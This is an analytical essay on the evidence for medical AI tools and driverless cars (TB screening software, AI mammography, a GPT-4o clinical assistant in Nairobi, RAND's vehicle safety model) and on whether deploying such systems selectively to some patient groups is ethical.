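The World Health Organization (WHO) has been more cautious in extending the use of TB software. It allows programmes to use the software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, but calls this recommendation conditional and the evidence for it low-certainty. It also advises programmes to set the threshold locally. In June 2025, WHO announced that six products had met its standard in an independent assessment, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

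*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the charity Médecins Sans Frontières chose a threshold score for its TB detection software in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila. Before the software arrived, radiologists sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a laboratory test. The team ran the same X-rays through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest score was 27, and the team chose a slightly lower starting threshold of 25 to miss fewer cases.

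Within two weeks, the software was referring 37.5% of people, more than the laboratory could handle, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it again, to 32. Referrals fell from 33% to 25%, and the share of screened people found to have TB fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The team may have missed some cases because of the higher threshold, or they may have been visiting streets with less TB.

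The team's method is practical, but matching the number of people the radiologists referred doesn't show that the software picked the same people. WHO's research programme on tropical diseases has published a more rigorous method, but Carnimeo and colleagues point out that it requires a full research study, which some screening programmes could not manage.

Even within one place, the same score can correspond to different risks for different groups. Sung and colleagues estimated that a man under 40 with a score of 0.47 had a 2% chance of a positive laboratory test. A woman of 40 or over reached that risk only at 0.89, partly because TB was less common in women and because older people have more lung abnormalities from other causes. Setting separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% without more false alarms. This small gain could have been due to chance in some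 of their alternative analyses.

Worodria and colleagues found that local thresholds reduced the differences between countries and groups, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over, or people who had previously had TB. Changing a threshold cannot help much if sick and healthy people in a group get similar scores.

### Why the age limit remains

TB looks different in children, often appearing as swollen lymph nodes in the chest. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* quotes a staff member in Manila who said the software "would miss it entirely". Carvalho, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis*, ran an adult program on X-rays from 179 children in Rio de Janeiro. It detected only 52% of the laboratory-confirmed cases, a small sample of 25.

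Makers have since trained software on children's X-rays. Min (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based computer-aided detection*, tested a version of qXR adapted for children on 665 children under 10 in four African countries. Its AUC, measured against the consensus of three radiologists, was 0.76 overall, ranging from 0.68 in Guinea to 0.87 in Uganda. It did better at sites with better images. Min concluded that the software was promising but not yet ready for clinical use.

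*Validation of a Paediatric-Optimized Computer-Aided Detection System for Tuberculosis* is more optimistic about the same version. Among 932 Gambian children, the software detected 54% of laboratory-confirmed cases. Because laboratory tests miss many children with TB, the paper also uses a statistical model that treats every test as fallible, and estimates a sensitivity of 79% to 89%. But a positive laboratory test is seldom wrong, so the 46% of confirmed cases that the software missed are hard to dismiss.

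New models built for children can also perform worse on data from other sources. *Multi-view deep learning framework for the detection of chest X-rays* describes one whose AUC fell from 0.903 on internal test data to 0.682 on external data. On this evidence, WHO is right to keep the age limit for now, even though many children live where no radiologist can read their X-rays.

### What a Swedish trial can show elsewhere

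The evidence on breast screening is much stronger. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

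Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end was just below the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

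Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, praised the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) but noted its limits. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It also recorded no data on race or ethnicity.

Results from other countries suggest that the benefit travels well:

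| Country | Cancers found per 1,000 screens without AI | With AI | Effect on healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 7.0 | 8.2 | False positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% |
| Germany | 5.7 | 6.7 | Recalls stayed about the same |
| South Korea | 5.0 | 5.7 | No significant change in recalls |

The Danish and German figures come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* and the Korean ones from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. None of these studies was randomised, and they did not all use AI in the same way. The Korean result is especially useful because it extends the evidence to a country where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

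Another country with trained radiologists and similar machines could reasonably introduce AI and monitor the results without repeating a trial of 100,000 women, but it should expect different numbers. In Sweden, about 8 in 1,000 women had a cancer, and roughly 30% of the women recalled would have had one. If cancer were half as common, that share would fall to about 18% even if the AI worked equally well. The trial offers little support for using AI alone where there are no radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

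The software changes as well. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Even with this apparent improvement, a hospital that sends every top-scoring mammogram to two radiologists would need to check that its workload hadn't changed.

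### What a hospital has to measure, and how many patients it needs

A hospital can test a program on its own patients before relying on it. *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* (van Kessel, Carter and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing this with a silent trial, in which the program runs on current patients but does not affect their care. The hospital needs to find out how often the program gives no result, how many of its alarms are correct and how many sick people it misses. It should compare these figures between groups of patients.

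Counting missed cases takes the most patients. If sensitivity is s and the hospital wants to know it to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, then:

sick people needed = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / m²

For a sensitivity of about 80%, that is 246 sick people for a margin of 5 percentage points, or 62 for a margin of 10. The hospital has to test many more people to find them:

| Program and place | Share with the disease | People needed, within 5 points | People needed, within 10 points |
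|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, Sweden | 0.8% | 30,800 | 7,800 |
| Sepsis, MetroHealth | 1.8% | 13,700 | 3,400 |
| Tuberculosis, Manila | 4.3% | 5,700 | 1,400 |
| Sepsis, Oregon | 6.4% | 3,800 | 1,000 |

MetroHealth had nearly 104,000 visits in just over a year, so it could collect 13,700 in about seven weeks. A rural hospital with 5,000 visits a year and the same sepsis rate would need almost three years, and Epic might have released another version by then. To collect as many visits from a group that makes up a tenth of patients, MetroHealth would need well over a year and the rural hospital 27 years.

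The hospital also has to find out which people without an alarm were sick. For mammography, this means waiting up to two years for interval cancers to appear. Sung and colleagues did not test the 83% of people with the lowest X-ray scores, and assumed that 0.1% of them had TB. If the true figure were 0.3%, the software's sensitivity at the maker's threshold would be 66% instead of 79%. By the rule of three, about 3,000 negative tests in this group would show that the rate was below 0.1%, but few screening programmes can spare 3,000 tests for people who are probably healthy.

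Medical records can also make a program look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis only when doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. With this method, a hospital that overlooks more sepsis would record fewer of the program's misses.

Large university hospitals can do this work, but many other hospitals skip it. Shared testing helps to some extent. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform, run by the non-profit FIND, that compares TB products on X-rays mostly from low- and middle-income countries. WHO still advises a short local study, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend that programmes check again after major software updates. Small hospitals could also pool their results, provided their patients and routines are similar. The four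 health systems in the sepsis study needed such different thresholds that a shared one would have suited few of them.

Checking alarms takes much less work. If about 20% of alarms are true, as at MetroHealth, a hospital can estimate the share of true alarms to within 10 percentage points by following up 62 of them. The rural hospital would have that many in under three months if its alarm rate matched MetroHealth's. Its staff would then know how much of their time was wasted on false alarms, but not how many patients the program had missed.

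## Comparing a weaker system with the help people actually have

A program may work less well on a hospital's patients than it did in the maker's tests. Withholding it protects those patients only if it would serve them worse than the care they would otherwise get, counting false alarms, cost and delay as well as missed cases. Because that care differs between hospitals, two hospitals can be right to make opposite decisions about the same program, even if it is equally accurate in both.

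### The same tool in two places

In an invented example, 1,000 people come for screening and 50 of them are ill. One town has a specialist who could examine them, and another has only a nurse. Both towns are considering the same tool:

| Who or what examines the patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill people found, out of 50 | False alarms among 950 healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 85% | 90% | 42 or 43 | 95 |
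| Tool | 70% | 80% | 35 | 190 |
| Nurse | 40% | 90% | 20 | 95 |

In the nurse's town, the tool finds 15 more ill people but raises 95 more false alarms, or about six for each extra case. That is probably worthwhile if a false alarm leads to a second photograph, but probably not if it leads to surgery. In the specialist's town, the tool misses seven or eight ill people the specialist would have found and also raises more false alarms.

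More generally, let f be the share of people who are ill, s the sensitivity and p the specificity. Let B be the good done by finding a case, H the harm done by a false alarm and C the extra cost per person of using the tool, all in the same units. Then:

gain per person = B × f × (s of tool − s of alternative) − H × (1 − f) × (p of alternative − p of tool) − C

The result depends heavily on f. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were ill, the tool would find three more of them than the nurse would and raise 99 more false alarms, or 33 for each extra case found.

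Delay can reverse the decision in the specialist's town. If the specialist is a long journey away and fewer than 82% of patients go, the tool finds more cases than the specialist. In Wolf and colleagues' trial with young people with diabetes, only 22% of those referred to a specialist had an eye examination within six months. At that rate, the specialist would find about 9 of the 50.

A shortage of follow-up appointments can reverse the decision in the nurse's town. The nurse refers 115 people and the tool refers 225. If the nearest hospital can see only 115 people and picks them at random from the tool's referrals, it will confirm about 18 cases, compared with 20 from the nurse's referrals. The town would have to pay for more appointments, or send the patients with the highest scores first, for the tool to improve on the nurse.

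The town could also use both the nurse and the tool. If it refers everyone either one flags, and their mistakes are independent, it will find 41 of the 50 ill people and raise 266 false alarms. In a real clinic, the result depends on what staff do with a tool's advice.

### An assistant for clinical officers in Nairobi

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries. In Kenya, most primary care patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an AI assistant for clinical officers at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

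The assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it. Penda randomly gave the assistant to half its clinicians at 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians then graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the assistant.

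Clinicians with the assistant made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. Graders often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the reduction is more informative than either error rate.

Patients did not clearly do better. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call. The median visit also took longer, 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0. At that pace, a clinician with a full waiting room would see about a fifth fewer patients, which could cancel out much of the benefit.

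### Whether better notes mean better care

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in the same chain that looked mainly at patients' health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, so the earlier worry about time may not be serious.

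After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reported this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant. The adjustment was reasonable, because one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. Still, the result is weak evidence of a benefit, because its direction depends on the adjustment.

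The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The assistant did improve the notes again. It cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

A study in Kano, Nigeria, gives a reason to be cautious about notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked 21 community health workers to examine 660 patients and write a care plan for each, then revise it after reading a language model's advice. A physician at the clinic examined and treated each patient separately, and later assessed the two plans without being told which was which.

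The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. A medicine was missing from 38% of the original plans. The advice cut that share by 2.5 percentage points, but it also led workers to order more useless tests. Yet the workers said the advice had improved care in 95% of cases.

Three academic doctors used the written records to review the plans for 59 of the patients. They found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academics had more training and may have been right, but Abaluck and colleagues suggest that reviews of notes can show an improvement that doctors who know the patients do not see. The error reductions that Korom and colleagues reported came from a review of notes, so they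 may overstate the improvement in care.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably give the Nairobi officers better advice, but they would still have to act on it. In the randomised trial, an expert panel rated 92% of a sample of red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed 20% of the alerts and ignored 23%. In Kano, workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that matched the physician's judgement.

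These studies support trying a cheap AI assistant in a town that has only a nurse. They do not show that it would make patients healthier, and none of them tested a program working without a trained person.

### Waiting for near-perfect cars

For driverless cars, the realistic alternative is mostly human drivers, who killed more than 37,000 people on American roads in 2016. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared two policies. One allows people to buy automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. In outline, their model calculates:

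deaths in a year = (human-driven miles × human death rate) + (automated miles × automated death rate)

In Kalra and Groves's model of self-driving cars, the user chooses how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve and how much driving increases. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios and found none in which waiting for safer cars saved lives in the long run. In one scenario, described in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of all miles after 40 years. These cars save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If they go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save 580,000 lives by 2070, even though people adopt them faster.

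The early cars themselves save few people. If they drove 1% of miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 37 of 37,000 deaths a year. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of miles would prevent about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit of starting early therefore comes from later improvement and wider use. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), the model's documentation, says that the model takes both as inputs and does not predict either.

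The main objection to the result is that waiting for better cars could save more lives, if engineers could build them without the early cars on the road. Early cars that never became more than 10% safer than human drivers would prevent only about 3,000 deaths a year, even if they drove 80% of miles. Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting might do little harm if cars could improve quickly without widespread deployment, but they called this implausible because cars learn from driving.

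It looks less implausible now. After driving less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, which would pass a 75% test. According to CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025), Jonathan Slotkin compared an earlier version of this record to a trial that researchers stop because the treatment plainly works. But the record covers injuries in a few cities, and Kalra and Groves were estimating deaths across the country. Waymo also put its cars on public roads early, in a small ODD, and learned from them there while people elsewhere waited, so it followed neither of their policies.

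Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to the 10% rule on other grounds. Nobody can measure a 10% improvement in deaths when the cars first go on sale. The comparison may also be unfair, because the average human drives a 12-year-old car. If automated cars do better only because they have automatic emergency braking, the realistic alternative is a person driving a car with the same feature, who might be safer than the computer driver. Total deaths could also fall while deaths among pedestrians or children rise. These are good reasons to measure more than total deaths, but delaying the cars can still do harm.

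Kalra thought the best policy was "probably somewhere in between", because one bad crash could turn the public against the technology. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a driverless vehicle company at the time.

### When "better than nothing" excuses too little

A government could use the realistic-alternative test to justify giving poor people an inferior service indefinitely. If a district has no doctor, almost any program will look good by comparison, and officials may feel less pressure to hire one.

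Suppose the nurse's town screens 1,000 people every year and had planned to hire the specialist after two years:

| Plan | Cases found in 5 years | Cases found in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, and no specialist | 175 | 350 |
| Nurse for two years, then specialist | 168 | 380 |
| Tool for two years, then specialist | 198 | 410 |

If buying the tool leads the town to cancel the specialist, its patients are worse off from the seventh year onwards. The town should therefore compare the tool with the care it would otherwise provide over the same period, not only with today's care. Even someone who gives priority to the worse off cannot approve the tool on its first-year results alone. But if no specialist is coming, refusing the tool leaves patients with the nurse's 20 cases a year.

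There is some evidence that staff are the better investment. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding one physician to a public clinic improved both care and patients' health. None of the language model studies has shown improvements in both. But buying a model does not have to mean spending less on staff. At 4 cents a patient, running the model for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits would cost about $16,000, although software, training and supervision would add to that. The price of such a tool is unlikely to be the reason a health ministry cancels a doctor's post.

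Another risk, raised by Agweyu and colleagues, is that clinicians who rely on the tool for years may lose some of their own skill. Korom and colleagues saw the opposite over ten weeks, when officers with the assistant began to make fewer of the mistakes that trigger a red alert, even before the assistant had commented. But ten weeks is too short to settle whether years of use would weaken their skill.

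Errors are also easier to overlook in places with few professionals. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, note that frontline providers often keep no medical records. Patients' reactions are a poor substitute for records. At Penda, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one, perhaps because the latter had got the medicine they wanted. The health workers in Kano reported a mistake by the model in only 0.5% of visits, but at the end of the study, more than half said it sometimes made mistakes.

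A clinic that justifies a tool as better than nothing should therefore pay someone to check a random sample of its cases. If it cannot afford that, it cannot know whether the tool is better than nothing.

### What a monitored pilot buys

The nurse's town has so far known how accurate the tool is. Suppose instead that nobody has tested it on people like these, and that it is equally likely to detect 70% of ill people or 30%. Suppose also that finding one case does as much good as ten false alarms do harm. Compared with the nurse, the results for every 1,000 people would be:

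| Tool's sensitivity | Change in cases found | Extra false alarms | Net gain, measured in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +15 | 95 | +55 |
| 30% | −5 | 95 | −145 |
| 50% | +5 | 95 | −45 |

The untested tool has an average gain of −45, the same as a tool known to detect 50%. If the town had to make a final decision now, it should refuse both. But retesting the known tool would change nothing, while testing the untested one might show that it is good.

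On average, the town loses 45 from a pilot with 1,000 people. Half the time, the pilot shows that the tool is good, and the town then gains 55 for every further 1,000 people. Otherwise, the town stops using the tool. The expected gains make up for the pilot's loss once about 1,600 more people have come for screening. After 20,000 more people, the expected net gain is about 505, equivalent to finding 50 more ill people with no extra false alarms.

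The sums leave out the cost of giving everyone in the pilot a reliable test, which the town needs to count missed cases. Fifty ill people are enough to tell 70% from 30%, but not from 60%, and this tool stops being worthwhile at roughly 60%. Running the pilot as a silent trial would give the town the same information without exposing anyone to the tool's mistakes.

Penda used several of these steps. Its staff reviewed 100 cases from an earlier version of the assistant and found no unsafe advice. During the 2025 study, the assistant also ran silently for the clinicians who did not have it, so researchers could see which alerts it would have shown them. In the first month, answers arrived too slowly and clinicians ignored many red alerts. Penda responded by making the software faster and coaching the staff, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in that month to 13% afterwards.

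Running an assistant silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, also carries a risk. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without access to the assistant, which had silently raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs. An infant in the other group also died after red alerts, which the clinician may never have seen because the display was unreliable at the time. Nobody could have known beforehand that these alerts were worth acting on, but the deaths are a reason to keep a pilot short and to decide in advance what result would end it. In the randomised trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping.

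For cars, a bigger pilot gives an answer sooner. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculated that 10,000 cars could cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in six weeks. A large fleet exposes the public to the same number of miles as a small one, but gives the company much less time to notice and correct a fault. Enlarging the fleet in steps is slower than starting with 10,000 cars, but limits how many people a fault can hurt before anyone finds it.

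Even a good pilot can miss rare harms. The randomised trial found no serious harm due to the assistant among 4,693 patients, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as one in 1,600. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 people a year. Penda would have to keep checking for such harms after the trial, and may have to do so on its own initiative, because Kenya's medical device regulator decided the assistant was outside its remit.

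## When withholding a system from some groups is justified

A program can be better than the available care for most patients and worse for a small group. Its developer can include the group anyway, leave it out, or withhold the program from everyone until it works for all. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (2024), Robert Vandersluis, who works on AI for the drug maker GSK, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu argue that leaving the group out is sometimes right.

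### A program for women only

Vandersluis and Savulescu name three options for the developer. Expedited deployment means releasing the program to everyone once it works well for most patients. Delayed deployment means waiting until it works well for every group. Selective deployment means releasing it only to the groups it works well for.

Their simpler example is the breast cancer program that Goetz and colleagues also discuss. Researchers at Cambridge built it with data from almost a million women, and it predicts how a woman will fare under different treatments. It does not cover men, who make up about one in a hundred of the 300,000 Americans who develop breast cancer each year and are 35% more likely than women to die of it. The argument for offering it to women only has four premises:

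1. Women with breast cancer need help urgently, and the program helps them now.
2. Men are no worse off if women have the program, because men's care stays the same.
3. Including men could harm them, because the disease differs between the sexes and there are too few data on men to learn how. It could also make the predictions for women worse.
4. Making a very large number of women wait, for the sake of equality with a small number of men, gives up too much.

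The conclusion is hard to reject if the premises are true, but two of them are less certain than they seem. Men's care could get worse if doctors lose skills they no longer use on women. The program is also expected to harm men, but no test has shown that it would. Clinical trials include very few men, so doctors already have to extrapolate from research on women when they treat men, and the program might do this no worse than they do.

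### DermAssist and the darkest skin

The harder example is DermAssist, a Google app that uses photographs to suggest what a skin problem might be. In 2020, Google's researchers reported that the program behind it was no worse than dermatologists and better than general practitioners and nurses. Google released the app in Europe the following year for people of all skin tones. But only 46 of the program's 16,530 training samples, and one of its 4,146 validation samples, came from people with the darkest of the six skin types dermatologists use.

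The program covered 26 conditions, so it had on average fewer than two training samples of the darkest skin per condition. The validation sample included only one such case. Even if the program got that case right, its true error rate on the darkest skin could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence.

Google said it had gathered more data before the launch. Vandersluis and Savulescu found no clinical trial of the app and no public figures on how it performed in use, so they could not tell whether it helped or harmed dark-skinned people. They discuss a hypothetical case in which it helps light-skinned people with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but harms dark-skinned people by missing their melanomas.

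The melanoma case resembles the breast cancer case in many ways. For every 30 light-skinned Americans with melanoma, there is one dark-skinned American with it. Dark-skinned patients are likely to be diagnosed later and have worse outcomes, and melanoma looks different on their skin. But dark-skinned people have suffered injustice in medicine, which may partly explain the missing data. Many have less access to healthcare, and some distrust researchers after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

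Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that a melanoma app for light-skinned people is not like an emergency room that turns Black patients away, because a hospital can admit those patients by changing a policy, whereas no policy change can make a program accurate. They admit that the distinction is not clear-cut, since data may be missing because nobody made the effort to collect them, and that Google, then worth about $1.5 trillion, could probably afford to do so. But they assume that money alone would not solve the problem quickly. Their argument depends heavily on this assumption, and a company that wants to use the argument should have to prove it.

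Their recommendation depends on what the tool would do to the smaller group:

| Effect on the smaller group | Can staff reliably tell who belongs to it? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| More good than harm, although the tool is less accurate | Not needed | Offer it to everyone, with accuracy stated for each group |
| More harm than good | Yes | Offer it to the other groups and withhold it from this one for now |
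| More harm than good | No | Delay it for everyone until it works reasonably well for this group |

The middle row comes with conditions. The developer has to explain openly why it is leaving people out and when it expects to include them, and urgently collect the missing data. Health services should make doctors' appointments easier and cheaper for those people to get, and train the doctors to recognise disease in them. Vandersluis and Savulescu also limit their conclusion to diseases that are rare in the excluded group. They do not extend it to diabetes, because it is common among darker-skinned people and researchers therefore have plenty of chances to collect data.

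### Levelling down and the priority view

Levelling down means making outcomes more equal by worsening them for the better off while helping nobody. If a regulator withdrew the breast cancer program, women would lose, and if no man gained, this would be levelling down. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has to say the result is better in at least one respect, which many people find absurd.

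Vandersluis and Savulescu rely instead on the priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Equality and Priority*. On this view, a benefit matters more if the person who gets it is worse off, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh it. In a simple version, if b(i) is the benefit to person i, and w(i) is a weight that is higher for people who are worse off, then:

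value of a policy = sum of w(i) × b(i)

Levelling down always lowers this total, whatever the weights, because it takes benefits from some people and gives none to others.

But delaying a tool is not always levelling down. A company that cannot sell its program until it works for everyone has a strong reason to collect the missing data quickly. Suppose this takes D years under such a ban, and S years if the company may sell to the majority in the meantime. Suppose also that the majority has N patients for each patient in the excluded group, and that every patient with a working tool gains the same amount each year. The ban is then better than selective deployment if a benefit to an excluded patient counts for more than w times as much as the same benefit to anyone else, where:

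w = N × D / (S − D)

With invented times, the results are:

| Majority patients per excluded patient (N) | Years to include everyone under a ban (D) | Years under selective deployment (S) | Weight needed to justify the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 2 | No weight is enough |
| 30 | 2 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.25 |

In the top row, the ban is pure levelling down. In the middle row, which uses the melanoma ratio, the ban helps dark-skinned patients, but justifying it would require counting a benefit to one of them 7.5 times as much as a benefit to another patient, which few people would do. In the bottom row, the groups are equal in size, and the ban is better even for someone who gives the worse off no priority. The case for selective deployment is therefore much stronger for a rare disease than for a common one, provided a ban would not speed up inclusion much more than assumed here.

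If a regulator can hold the company to a two-year deadline, doing so is better than either policy, because the majority gets the tool at once and the excluded group waits no longer than it would under the ban.

Past injustice is a further problem for the priority view, because its weights depend on how badly off people are and not on why. Two equally sick patients get the same weight, even if one is sick because of a health service's wrongdoing. Someone who thinks wronged people are owed a remedy will therefore find the view incomplete. They need not favour withholding a useful app from light-skinned patients, since that would not remedy the wrong. Responsibility would more naturally fall on the institutions that caused the gap or profited from it, and they could fund the missing research. So the priority view gives a good reason to reject levelling down, but it does not show that dark-skinned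 patients are owed only easier appointments.

### When everyone gains but some gain more

The excluded group would often benefit from the system too, but less than others. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, describe a hypothetical program that detects 97% of serious diabetic eye disease in members of an ethnic minority and 100% in everyone else. Trained human graders detect 90% in both groups. The program makes both groups better off but widens the gap between them. If members of the minority made up 7.3% of referrals with human graders, because fewer of them can take time off work for screening, they would make up 7.1% with the program.

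A strict egalitarian would forbid the program, and a moderate one would see something wrong with it even if the hospital should use it. On the priority view, it is an improvement, though the developer may still have a duty to improve it further for the minority. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that, since reasonable people disagree about this, regulators and campaigners should not condemn the program as biased.

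They reach a different verdict if the program detects only 89% in the minority. The doctor would then give those patients less than the usual standard of care, which is wrong under every theory of justice they consider. Using the program only on other patients keeps the benefit and leaves the minority no worse off.

A real program in Singapore that screens for diabetic eye disease raises the same question. It works less well for the Malay minority than for the Chinese majority, according to Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues (2024) in *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World*. They would allow such a tool if it reduces the influence of existing biases, or if the benefit is large and every group shares in it, "even if unevenly", as *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* quotes them. Savulescu is an author of all three of these ethical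 arguments, so they don't independently support one another.

The minimum standard can block a program that improves on the care patients already get. If the minority's own clinics find only 70% of cases, for example, a program that finds 89% would help their patients a good deal. It makes sense to use the program for now, but the government should have to meet the general standard within a stated time.

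### How a temporary exclusion can last

A restriction described as temporary may never end. For example, few makers of medical AI have widened a device's label to include children.

Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that some groups are too small for any program ever to serve safely, and that people in these groups are better off with human care. For larger groups, they say society should pay for inclusion even if it costs more per person, and should be willing to pay more for groups that have suffered greater disadvantage. This is a good principle, but a company has little reason to act on it unless someone requires or pays it to do so.

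Some ethical guidance could make the smallest groups wait even longer. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* advises developers to consider how many people each performance gap affects when deciding which gaps to correct. That is sensible for a developer with a limited budget, but if every developer does it, the gaps affecting the smallest groups will always be corrected last.

Allowing companies to exclude some groups could also change how they design their products from the start. Vandersluis and Savulescu concede that a company might build a cheaper version for the majority and make a "vague promise" of future versions. They want regulators to check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the company carries out its plan to end it on time.

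Requiring equal accuracy from the start is a risky alternative to withholding a system. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model in which such a rule can harm disadvantaged patients, even if the two patient groups differ only in how much it costs to improve the program for them. Doctors in the model care about their patients but also earn money by using AI, and the rule distorts their decisions about when to use it. The paper also cites work by Fu and colleagues in which a fairness rule leads a firm to invest less in learning, which can leave everyone worse off. A model like this shows that harm is possible but not how often it happens. A deadline for testing the program on excluded patients would not require equal accuracy, so it may avoid the problem.

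Patients excluded from a system still depend on doctors. Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, warns that human expertise may decline in the long run as algorithms take over, and that people with rare diseases would suffer most because they would still rely on it. A cancer doctor who sees a hundred women for every man learns most of the job from treating women. If a program makes the routine judgements about women, the doctor may become worse at treating men, so the program could harm men even though it is never used on them.

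This directly challenges the premise that men lose nothing. Nobody has shown that expertise has been lost, and the loss would probably take years to appear. Feldblyum Le Blevennec argues that hospitals can deploy such programs ethically only if they preserve the expertise. One way would be to concentrate rare cases in specialist centres. About 3,000 American men develop breast cancer each year, so ten centres could see 300 each, though many of the men would have to travel far.

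### Drawing a line around a group

A rule that excludes men from the breast cancer program is easy to apply, because hospitals record sex and most patients fit one category. Skin tone varies continuously, and a phone app would have to ask users for their skin type or judge it from a photograph, perhaps taken in poor light. Users whose skin type was excluded could choose another to get access. Vandersluis and Savulescu note that the breast cancer program might also be unreliable for trans women and very young women. Excluding every group with too few data could produce more rules than any clinic could follow. Vandersluis and Savulescu also consider software that detects unfamiliar patients one at a time, but such software is not yet reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

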